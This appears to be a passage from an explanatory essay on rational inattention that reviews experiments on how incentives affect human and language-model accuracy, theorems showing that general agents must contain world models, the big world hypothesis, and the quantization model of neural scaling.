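Users can also spend their savings on accuracy. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that demand for deeper reasoning grows as tokens get cheaper, with models using the extra computation to check and refine their reasoning. Demirer and colleagues found that users moved to more capable models during 2025. Weighted by tokens, the median model's score on an index of AI capability rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year, while the average price per token stayed about the same. This suggests that users spent much of the saving on quality,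 though a higher score doesn't prove that the answers they received were more accurate.

How much quality users wanted depended on the work. Late in 2025, the models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. About 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Presumably, most users did not think the extra accuracy was worth the cost.

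## Whether higher stakes buy more accuracy

In Sims's model, people are more attentive when the stakes are higher, just as they are when information is easier to process. Experimenters can test this prediction by paying people more for right answers. Higher pay makes people try harder, but whether they become more accurate depends on the kind of mistake they are making.

### Paying people to count

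In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, Caplin and Dean (2013) showed 46 students a screen of 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red. The students had to work out which, with no time limit. A right answer carried a prize of $2, $10, $20 or $30, and each student answered 50 questions at each prize. The experimenters paid for only one of the 200 questions, picked at random, so a right answer was worth between 1 and 15 cents on average.

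The share of right answers rose from 62% at a $2 prize to 77% at a $30 prize. Among individual students, 54% chose significantly differently at different prizes, and 83% showed no significant drop in accuracy as the prize rose.

Accuracy rose with the prize, as Sims's model predicts, but by much less. Under his cost function, the logarithm of the odds of being right is proportional to the prize, so odds of 62 to 38 at $2 should grow to more than 1,000 to 1 at $30. The actual odds at $30 were about 3.3 to 1. This comparison is rough because the average combines careful students with careless ones. Still, it suggests that attention can respond to stakes much more weakly than Sims's cost function implies. Csaba's wider family of cost functions allows for this weaker response.

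A second experiment tested whether people look most carefully where the prize is largest. The screen now showed 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. In one version, telling 29 from 31 earned $10 and telling 69 from 71 earned $1. Another version swapped the prizes. Across the two versions, the 24 students were right about 73% of the time when $10 was at stake and 65% of the time when $1 was.

Caplin and Dean also raised the stakes by adding an option, as in the earlier example of the farmer. Students first chose between a safe option that always paid 23 and a second option that paid 20 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. When there were 51, they chose the second option 23% of the time. The experimenters then added a third option that paid much more than the others with 49 red balls and much less with 51. This gave students a better reason to look closely, and they chose the second option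 in 31% to 39% of cases with 51 red balls.

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied the reward more finely. They asked 81 people to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, again without a time limit. Each person did this at 100 reward levels, from a 1% to a 100% chance of winning a prize of $10 or $20. Only one of the 100 answers counted, so even the best-paid question was worth no more than 20 cents on average.

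Seventy participants gave answers consistent with rational inattention, but this is a weak test because someone whose accuracy never changes also passes it. Only 42 of those 70, about half of all participants, became measurably more accurate at higher rewards.

For 29 of those 42, Dewan and Neligh could not reject the possibility that accuracy jumped suddenly at some reward level. A person might guess when the reward is below a certain level and count every dot when it is higher. With one question per reward level, it is hard to tell a jump from a steep rise, so the number of people whose accuracy jumped may be much smaller. A cost function with a fixed cost, which produces such a jump, was the best fit for about a quarter of the people who responded to rewards, and Sims's cost function or a generalization of it was the best fit for about two-thirds.

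### A month's income for a right answer

Participants in these experiments can be more accurate by counting more carefully. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) chose problems where the way to improve is often less obvious, and they offered far more money. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi the chance to earn a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a right answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

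The problems included several well-known traps:

- **Bat and ball.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but the right answer is 5.
- **Mammogram.** One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure.
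- **Four cards.** Each card has a number on one side and a color on the other, and the visible sides are 3, 8, green and brown. To test the claim that every even number has green on the back, one must turn over the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, which cannot disprove the claim.

The students also saw easier versions of the last two types of problem. One version of the mammogram problem gave numbers of women instead of percentages and included a diagram. The easier card problem asked whom to check in a bar that serves alcohol only to adults.

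| Type of problem | Right answers, $1.30 bonus | Right answers, $130 bonus | Increase in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Mammogram, percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Mammogram, numbers of women | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colors | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Cards, drinkers in a bar | 59% | 62% | 28% |

The larger bonus led students to spend 39% more time on the tasks on average, but accuracy improved significantly only on the bat-and-ball type. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the harder versions of the mammogram and card problems. On the easier versions, it could not rule out gains of up to 18 points for the mammogram problem and 14 for the card problem.

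Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. They generated a number from each student's phone number and year of birth, then asked whether some quantity was above or below it. When this number was 10 higher, the student's estimate was about 5 higher, regardless of the bonus offered.

Economists had expected the money to matter more. A group of 68 researchers and students predicted that performance would improve by about 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

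### Errors that more care does not reveal

In the bat-and-ball problem, unlike the others, a wrong answer is easy to check. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the two together cost 120, which is too much. A student who takes another minute can find the mistake without any new idea.

Checking helps much less with the mammogram problem. Someone who answers 80%, because the test detects 80% of cancers, can reread the question and find that figure confirmed. The mistake is to ignore how rare cancer is. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 who don't have it. Rechecking the 80% figure doesn't lead the person to count those 95 women.

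In the theory, higher stakes multiply what an agent believes a matter is worth, which may be very different from its true worth. In the earlier example, the agent that underestimated the 50th matter would keep ignoring it until the stakes had risen 25-fold. If the agent believed that the matter had no bearing on its decision, no increase in stakes would be enough, since any multiple of zero is zero. A student who does not see that the rarity of cancer matters is in this position.

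Consistent with this account, the students rated their confidence in their answers to the card problems at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, and the larger bonus hardly changed their ratings. Within each bonus level, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. Enke and colleagues conclude that these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort, and that their results cast doubt on rational inattention as an explanation for such biases.

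Changing the wording of the mammogram problem helped more than increasing the bonus. With the small bonus, students were right 11% of the time when they saw percentages and 25% of the time when they saw numbers of women and a diagram that showed them what they had overlooked.

The experiment is a limited guide to important decisions in ordinary life. The larger bonus added only about 72 seconds per question, and no student used all the available time. Enke and colleagues cannot tell whether students stopped because thinking was too tiring, because they were overconfident, or because they believed more thought would not help. People with a month's income at stake can also often ask someone else or take a few days to learn the right method, which the students could not do in the laboratory.

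### How reasoning models respond to difficulty

For reasoning models, the counterpart to the students' response time is the amount of text they write before they answer. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models adjust this effort to the difficulty of a problem. Each of their 3,000 problems listed 3 to 16 on/off variables and the results of several trials. The model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome, given the logical rule that connected them.

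One method is to test each pair of variables against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that don't fit, which requires keeping track of many pairs at once. How many pairs a trial eliminates depends on the rule. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial and the outcome occurs. Of the 120 possible pairs, 28 remain if the rule requires both variables to be on, but 64 remain if it requires exactly one.

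Hu and colleagues gave the problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, and to a related model from each family without the same reasoning training. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, and switched towards elimination as the number grew. They switched less under the exactly-one rule, where elimination helps less, and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. R1 was close to perfectly accurate on every rule, and its answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

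Hu and colleagues say that nobody had trained the models to save computation, and they conclude that sensible use of limited resources can emerge without such training. Alternatively, they suggest, long answers may compensate for a limited ability to track intermediate results internally. In any case, longer answers to harder problems are weak evidence of deliberate allocation, because an agent that simply works until it finishes would also produce them.

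The exam experiments by Fan and colleagues support this caution. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and token use fell from 0.33 on 5-question exams to 0.11 on 20-question exams, where planning mattered most. Fan and colleagues infer that the models react to difficulty while working on a question and do not set effort aside for it in advance.

### When longer thinking helps

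If a model thought longer when more was at stake, its accuracy would improve only on some questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Length makes little difference on easy questions, which models get right anyway, or on the hardest ones, which they can't solve. On questions a model sometimes solves, accuracy is highest when the reasoning is about as long as in its average successful attempt, or slightly shorter.

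*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that models give shorter answers to easier problems but still tend to think for too long. Training a model to prefer shorter answers, without any information about which answers were correct, reduced its token use while its accuracy remained fairly high.

Very long reasoning often goes with wrong answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct reasoning is shorter on average than incorrect reasoning for DeepSeek-R1 and two other model families. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 93% for fairly short reasoning and was only 44% for the longest tenth of its answers. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84% right in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. Models can also reason for longer because a problem is hard for them, so these figures do not show that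 stopping R1 earlier would have made it more accurate.

Users can often pay for more thinking by choosing a higher effort setting. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that this often brings only small gains in accuracy, although thinking already makes up about 95% of the cost in the median run with reasoning turned on. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds no significant change in performance at higher effort on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. As with the Nairobi students, extra thinking helps little when something other than time limits accuracy.

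### Telling a model what is at stake

In several experiments, researchers have told language models that some answers are worth more than others. *Artificial Effort* (2026), by Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, is the closest to a laboratory test with people. It tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and counting the zeros in a table. The models got 68.1% of answers right when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

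Belotti and colleagues argue that language models have no effort to adjust, because the same fixed process runs whatever the prompt says about money. This claim is too strong for reasoning models, which can write more or less before answering. The experiment also left the models little room to respond to a bonus, because it set reasoning effort to high where possible and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. The models solved every addition problem even without a bonus, so more thinking could not have helped there. And a model that has no use for money has no clear reason to try harder when promised some.

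Exam points avoid this last problem because the instructions ask the model to maximize its score. But the points had little effect on the models that Fan and colleagues tested. Asking the models to plan how to use the budget led them to spread their effort over more questions, but they did not prioritize the ones worth more points.

The strongest models in that experiment, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, did substantial work on 23% and 29% of the questions in the 20-question exams, compared with 40% for the five smaller models.

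Models might find it easier to plan their effort before they start than to divide it while solving problems. In *TRIAGE* (2026), Al Nazi and Roy Dipta gave each of 20 models a set of problems with point values and a total token budget. Before starting, the model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. The researchers had already recorded which problems the model could solve and how many tokens it used on each, so they could compare its plan with the best possible one.

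The plans fell well short of the best ones, especially when the token allocations were binding. Under that rule, a model that set aside 2,000 tokens for a problem that had taken it 2,500 scored nothing on it and still lost the 2,000. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found budgeting errors even in sets containing only problems the model had solved before. A model can therefore know how many points a question is worth and still misallocate its effort because it misjudges how much thinking the question requires.

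Some instructions do change the length of a model's reasoning. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on simple calculation problems. Its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer under a prompt that praised caution than under one that praised confident, concise answers. At high effort, it got 19 of 24 answers right with the cautious prompt and 16 of 24 with the confident one. At medium effort, there was no difference. The samples are very small, and the prompts rewarded a style of answering instead of raising the stakes.

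Models can still make superficial errors when a situation is obviously serious. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 high-stakes situations involving health, money, careers or legal rights. They described the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss, such as a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. The wording changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of the groups of matched prompts, although most of these changes were in how uncertain the advice was, and few were direct reversals.

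These results cannot show whether the models were more careful than usual, because there were no low-stakes versions of the same situations to compare. But Zhang and colleagues substantially reduced the effect by putting the probabilities into a standard form, much as the diagram helped the students with the mammogram problem.

### Whose stakes count

The Nairobi students stood to receive $130 themselves. In the theory, higher stakes make an agent attend more closely because U, the payoff in Sims's formula, is the agent's own. When a hospital starts using a language model, mistakes do more harm to patients and the hospital, but this doesn't automatically change anything in the model.

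The earlier example of an agent that gains v × ln(1 + c) from c units of thinking shows how large the gap can be. Suppose developers train a model with a reward that sets v = 1 for every question and subtracts 1/11 for each unit of thinking. A model that learns to maximize this reward will use 10 units on each question. But for the hospital, v may be 100 on a question about a drug dose. With the same deduction for thinking, the hospital would want the model to use 1,099 units, for a net benefit of about 600. The model still uses 10 units, and the net benefit is about 239.

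Developers could narrow this gap by penalizing some mistakes more heavily in training. Hu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's training as rewarding correct final answers. This kind of reward counts all correct answers equally unless developers give some more weight. If they gave medical questions more weight, a model might learn to recognize them and use more computation on them. But it could do this only when the prompt indicates the stakes. A bare request to multiply 0.15 by 82 could be for a school exercise or a patient's dose.

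The operator, the organization using the model, usually knows what the answer is for. It can choose a more capable model, have someone check the answers, or ask for more thinking. The GPT-OSS models in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) have low, medium and high effort settings that the user selects. *MetaCtrl* adds a separate trained controller that decides during reasoning whether to continue, change direction or stop. A hospital could use tools like these to devote more reasoning to medication doses than to appointment reminders, even if the model itself gave both the same weight.

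An operator that responds to stakes in this way responds to its own stakes. If the employer in the earlier examples turns away a good applicant, the applicant may lose far more than the $10,000 that her firm loses, but she does not count his loss. If she screens applications with a language model, she will pay for as much thinking as is worthwhile for the firm, unless the law or her own concern for applicants gives her a reason to pay for more.

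## How what matters grows with capability

The list of matters an agent might model depends partly on what the agent can do, though most of the earlier examples keep the list fixed and change only how hard each one is to model or how much is at stake. A more capable agent makes more kinds of decisions, and each one can give it a reason to learn something it used to ignore. Its surroundings may also become more complicated, especially if other agents are becoming more capable too.

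### New options and new goals

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. While no treatment exists, a test for the disease is worth nothing to the hospital. Now suppose a new treatment has a benefit of 100 for each sick patient and a harm of 10 for each healthy one. Treating everyone would do more harm than good. Testing everyone and treating only the sick has an average benefit of 2 per patient, so the test is now worth up to 2 per patient.

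A better option can also make a fact irrelevant again. If a later version of the treatment is free and harmless, the hospital can give it to everyone and gain the same 2 per patient without testing anybody.

The number of possible interactions between options grows faster than the number of options. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, while 100 drugs form 4,950. If a hospital goes from 10 drugs to 100 and can study ten times as many pairs, it still ignores a larger share of the pairs. This may do little harm, because the drugs in most pairs hardly affect each other.

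A wider range of goals has a similar effect. Suppose each goal has a 1% chance of depending on any given fact. An agent with one goal can then use 1% of facts, an agent with 100 goals can use about 63%, and an agent with 1,000 goals can use nearly all of them. The agent can also reuse what it learns. A robot that works out how a door opens can use that knowledge in every task that takes it through the door. If a fact is equally useful for k goals, its stakes are k times as high but learning it takes no more computation, so a general agent has reason to learn many things that a specialist should ignore.

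### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have some representation of its surroundings. For such agents, this rules out the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

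Their world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the world moves to another state with some fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities.

The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

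The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show that an observer who sees only how such an agent acts on different goals can work out every transition probability p with an error of at most

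√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent's behavior must therefore contain this information, however the agent works inside and however its developers trained it.

In the proof, an observer estimates how often an action succeeds from the choices the agent makes. Suppose a robot's attempts to loosen a bolt succeed 70% of the time. The observer gives it the goal of succeeding either at most k times or more than k times in ten attempts, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these options. If k is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. If k is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. The best possible robot therefore switches to "at most" when k reaches 7, and the observer can infer that it succeeds about seven times in ten. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

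The table gives the largest possible error for a transition that happens 90% of the time and for one that happens 0.1% of the time.

| Goal depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error for a 90% transition | Largest error for a 0.1% transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.9 | 13.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 101 | 0.5 | 6.0 points | 0.63 points |
| 101 | 0.1 | 4.5 points | 0.47 points |
| 401 | 0.1 | 2.2 points | 0.24 points |
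| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.45 points | 0.047 points |

Making goals about four times as long halves the largest error. Greater competence also reduces it, but even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is even smaller, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n, for agents that are very competent at long goals.

The agent's error can be proportionally larger for rare events. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for a transition with a 0.1% probability can be nearly five times that probability, so the agent could behave as if the transition never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short goals or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

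The formula implies that the error is sure to be smaller than p only once the goal depth exceeds roughly 2/(p(1 − δ)), which is about 2,200 here. Goals ten times as long therefore require an agent to take account of events a tenth as likely. The number of events this adds depends on how thick the tail of the distribution is, as in the world of a million matters. The agent needs to know about ten times as many events if the probability of the i-th most common event is proportional to 1/i, and about three times as many if it is proportional to 1/i².

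Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. As they gave agents more experience, the agents managed longer goals, and the average error of the model recovered from their behavior fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. However, the agents became more competent because the researchers gave them more experience, so the experiment doesn't show that having more goals makes an agent learn more about its world.

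### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors and succeeds only if the one it picks opens at once. It only needs to know which door opens more often. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened 2% and 1% of the time or 99% and 98% of the time, so an observer cannot infer either probability from its behavior.

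Agents with narrow goals can also remain ignorant of most of their world. The proof recovers a transition probability by using goals that involve that transition, so the theorem doesn't require a robot that is competent only at kitchen tasks to know about the garden. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the same view of agent design, holding that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

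The theorem also doesn't account for the resources an agent needs to acquire knowledge. It describes what an agent must know to reach a given level of competence, but reaching that level may not be worth those resources. If a better model would take too many resources, the agent can accept a higher failure rate or turn down the longest goals. A rationally inattentive agent would do this, so the theorem is compatible with rational inattention at any level of capability.

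*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the other restrictions. The original proof covers only agents that always act the same way in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extends it to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below 0.5, though an observer learns less from them.

He also shows that we can learn more from much simpler choices. Suppose a perfectly competent agent would rather aim for 21 failures in a row than for one success, but would rather aim for one success than for 22 failures in a row. The chance of success must then be between about 9.9% and 10.3%. With choices like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

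Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state of the world, but only if their goals concern the world's true state. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may need to know much less. A robot whose goal is to keep a machine running has to understand the machine, but one whose goal is to keep the machine's warning light off may only need to know how to unplug the light. The extension sets no deadline for reaching a goal, and Cifuentes notes that it might fail for agents that lose something by being slow.

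Working in changing conditions can require more knowledge than working towards many goals. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must know what causes what to adapt to changes in its environment. Suppose two gauges in a factory always move together because one controls the other. A robot can pursue any goal in that factory without knowing which gauge controls the other, but if someone may replace one of them, it needs to know. More things can therefore become worth knowing as an agent works in more places, even if its goals stay the same.

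### A world too big to model

Because the theorem's world is finite, an agent could in principle become capable enough to model all of it. The big world hypothesis is that this will not happen for many real problems. *AI Seminar Series 2023*, from the Alberta AI institute Amii, summarizes Khurram Javed's talk on the idea. In such problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best way to act even with unlimited data.

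Javed published the hypothesis in 2024 with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring. They explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton considers it obvious that the world is far more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. For instance, the thoughts of the investors interviewing him matter to him, but he cannot simulate their minds. He also mentions physical details such as friction and wear in a robot's motors. Javed adds that there are infinitely many things to learn.

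The argument about other agents can hold however much computation grows, as long as the others benefit from the growth too. Suppose an agent deals with 100 others, each as complex as itself. Using all of its capacity, it could completely model only one of them. If every agent becomes a thousand times larger, the first agent can still model only one of the 100. It could model a larger share only if it grew faster than the others.

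Rivals can also make new facts relevant. Suppose two shops sell umbrellas, and each has to set its price a day ahead. As long as the second shop changes its price only once a month, the first can check the price tag. If the second shop then installs software that adjusts its price to the weather forecast and its remaining stock, the first shop needs to know both to predict tomorrow's price. If the first shop responds with software of its own, the second has to learn the rules that software follows.

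Other agents make the world larger, but an agent rarely needs a complete model of its rivals. The first shop only has to predict the other shop's price and can ignore the rest of how it works. A capable rival may also have reason to be unpredictable. If a football player picks the side for a penalty kick at random, the goalkeeper gains nothing by studying the player's habits.

Sutton concludes in the Sequoia Capital interview that an agent must keep learning, because it only has the capacity for an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in. Suppose a delivery robot can remember 1,000 of the million facts about a city's streets. It should remember its current neighborhood and replace those facts when it moves on. With ten times the memory it can cover ten neighborhoods, but it still has to forget some streets to learn others. What it leaves out changes as it moves, so a fixed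 list of what it ignores would soon be out of date.

If both the big world hypothesis and the theorem are right, no agent can be competent at every long task in the real world, because none could hold the model this would require. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that training an agent to generalize widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. An agent that cannot acquire such a model will have to learn as it goes, and it can learn only as fast as it can interact with its surroundings.

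### An agent inside its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the hypothesis into a formal model. Researchers usually model an agent as separate from its environment, so they have to impose a limit on the agent's size. This paper makes the agent part of its environment, which limits the agent's size automatically.

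Their example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. At each step, every cell changes color or stays the same according to a fixed rule about its eight neighbors. This rule lets patterns of cells carry out any computation, so an agent can be a pattern on the grid. Some of its cells store memory, and others take in information or pass on its actions.

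Such an agent occupies a finite number of cells in an infinite grid. If it has 1,000 cells of memory, it can store an exact copy of at most 1,000 other cells, and storing that many uses all its memory. Adding memory makes the agent larger, but never as large as the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that no such agent can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

This limit does not by itself give the agent a reason to keep learning. An agent whose only goal is to turn one cell black could learn how to do so and stop. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a particular goal, which they call interactivity. It is

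K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future inputs and actions, either from scratch or with the past available. If that program takes 800 bits from scratch and 300 bits with the past available, interactivity is 500 bits. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random scores low because its past does not help to predict its future. To score high, it must behave in complicated ways that build on its experience.

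Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse on a version of the goal that a computer can estimate.

The estimate compares two copies of a predictor, one that keeps learning and one that does not. The agent scores well if the learning copy predicts its behavior much better than the frozen copy does. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero by definition, and the result is weak evidence about agents with other goals. Lewandowski and colleagues say the idea that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting is speculative.

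Their experiment uses this estimate to compare two kinds of neural network. The agent observes only its own actions, so it has to keep inventing behavior that its predictor can learn but has not learned yet. One network is linear, so its layers only multiply and add. The other also has a nonlinear step (ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network represent far more kinds of behavior.

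The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions in slowly changing waves, while the nonlinear network's performance collapsed and its actions showed no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot, even though a linear network with many layers can represent only what a single linear layer can. The extra layers seem to help by letting the network change faster.

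The experiment suggests that a network able to represent more is not necessarily better at continuing to learn. It can't show that the real world is too big for an agent, because the test has no outside world. The formal model doesn't show this either, because nearly all of an infinite grid may be irrelevant to an agent's goals, and the agent could then ignore that part without doing worse at them.

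### The case for simple solutions

The opposing view is that many problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can represent fully. There are infinitely many sums, but someone who learns to carry digits can do any of them. In Omohundro's example of an agent on a line with food at one end, the best behavior is always to move left, however complicated the surroundings are. On this view, the size of the solution is what matters, and a single rule can handle any number of separate problems.

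Much research assumes problems of this kind. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically uses environments of limited size, so an agent can in principle grow larger than its environment. Once it has found the best solution to an unchanging problem, it doesn't need to learn anything more.

However, simple rules do not guarantee a simple solution. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody knows how to play it perfectly. An agent also needs to know the state a rule applies to. Someone who knows the rule of the Game of Life can't predict what a region of the grid will look like in 100 steps without knowing the current color of a great many cells. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since they know much more about the physics of the atmosphere than about its exact state at any moment.

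Self-driving cars are a disputed case. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang points out that many newer companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. If this works, a simulated world far smaller than the real one contains most of what a car needs to know. Javed replies that engineers repeatedly had to correct simulators that didn't match real roads, so human experts were supplying what was missing. Sutton expects that cars will still encounter surprises when they drive. Both sides could be right about different parts of the problem, since most driving is routine but the rare exceptions can be the most dangerous.

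### What each view predicts

These views imply different outcomes as an agent becomes more capable. The table shows an agent that can attend to 1,000 matters at first, then 10,000, then 100,000. The numbers of relevant matters are invented for illustration.

| View | Relevant matters | Attended matters | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple solution | 5,000 throughout | 1,000 → 5,000 → 5,000 | 80% → 0% → 0% |
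| Big world of fixed size | 1 billion throughout | 1,000 → 10,000 → 100,000 | 99.9999% → 99.999% → 99.99% |
| World that grows faster than the agent | 10,000 → 200,000 → 4 million | 1,000 → 10,000 → 100,000 | 90% → 95% → 97.5% |

In every row, the number of things the agent attends to rises at first, so evidence that larger AI systems know more facts doesn't show which view is right. In the first row, the number stops rising once the agent has learned everything relevant, and more computation then helps only with other problems. In the other two rows, it keeps rising as long as the agent grows.

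The share of relevant matters that is ignored falls to zero in the first row, barely changes in the second and rises in the third. As in the earlier examples, these shares do not measure the loss from ignoring those matters.

The views also disagree about what happens to an agent that stops learning. If a problem has a simple solution and the agent has found it, freezing the agent does no harm. If the world is too big, a frozen agent should do worse than an equally large one that keeps learning, especially when it moves to a part of the world it knows poorly. Researchers could test this by running two copies of the same system on a long series of tasks and letting only one learn. To separate the effect of the world's size from the effect of changes in it, they would need to include places whose rules stay the same.

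In a talk that Amii summarizes, Javed argued that learning methods that work well when an agent has more capacity than its problem requires can fail when the world is much larger than the agent. Success on small problems is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will work on large ones. Javed considers methods that learn continually and need little computation more promising for big worlds.

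Sutton complains in the Sequoia Capital interview that the weights of large language models, the numbers that store what they learned in training, never change while people use the models. Huang answers that the models do learn within a conversation and can store memories about their users. A fair test would have to let the copy with frozen weights use notes and a long prompt, because these may provide much of the local knowledge that Sutton expects an agent to need.

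## Where language models remain inaccurate as they grow

Language models tend to get common facts right and miss rare ones, much as a rationally inattentive agent might. In language models, this pattern results from training, not from a decision that rare facts aren't worth learning. In the main stage of training, software adjusts a model's weights to better predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and facts that appear more often in that text have more effect on the weights.

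Suppose a country's capital appears 10,000 times in the training text and a rare side effect of a drug appears ten times. If knowing either fact reduces prediction error by five bits each time it appears, learning the capital saves 50,000 bits in total and learning the side effect saves 50, though the side effect might matter more to a hospital. Frequency plays the role in training that stakes play in Sims's model, so a fact's absence from a language model is weak evidence that the fact is unimportant. Developers come closest to deliberately choosing what the model learns when they decide how large to make it and which texts to include or repeat.

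### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each one is a fact or a skill that the model either has or lacks. They rank the quanta by how often each helps to predict the text, and assume that the k-th helps in a share of cases proportional to

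1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. A well-trained model learns the quanta in that order. Once it has learned the first n, its remaining avoidable loss (average prediction error) comes from all the later ones, and is proportional to 1/n^α. The agent in the world of a million matters also worked down a ranked list, but its list followed the importance of each matter to the agent.

If every quantum takes up the same amount of space, a model ten times as large can learn ten times as many. The amount of text limits learning more tightly. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum and α is 0.4, ten times as much text lets it learn only about five times as many, because later quanta are so rare.

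Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles, whose frequencies followed the formula. In each puzzle, a neural network had to compute whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one fairly suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly because they learned different puzzles at different times.

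Real language models fit the theory less well. In Pythia, a family of open models, average loss fell with size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083, although the largest of the seven models did not follow the trend. At that rate, a model ten times as large has only about 17% less loss, and halving the loss takes a model more than 4,000 times as large. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token draws on many quanta. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory then allows for both sudden and gradual improvement.

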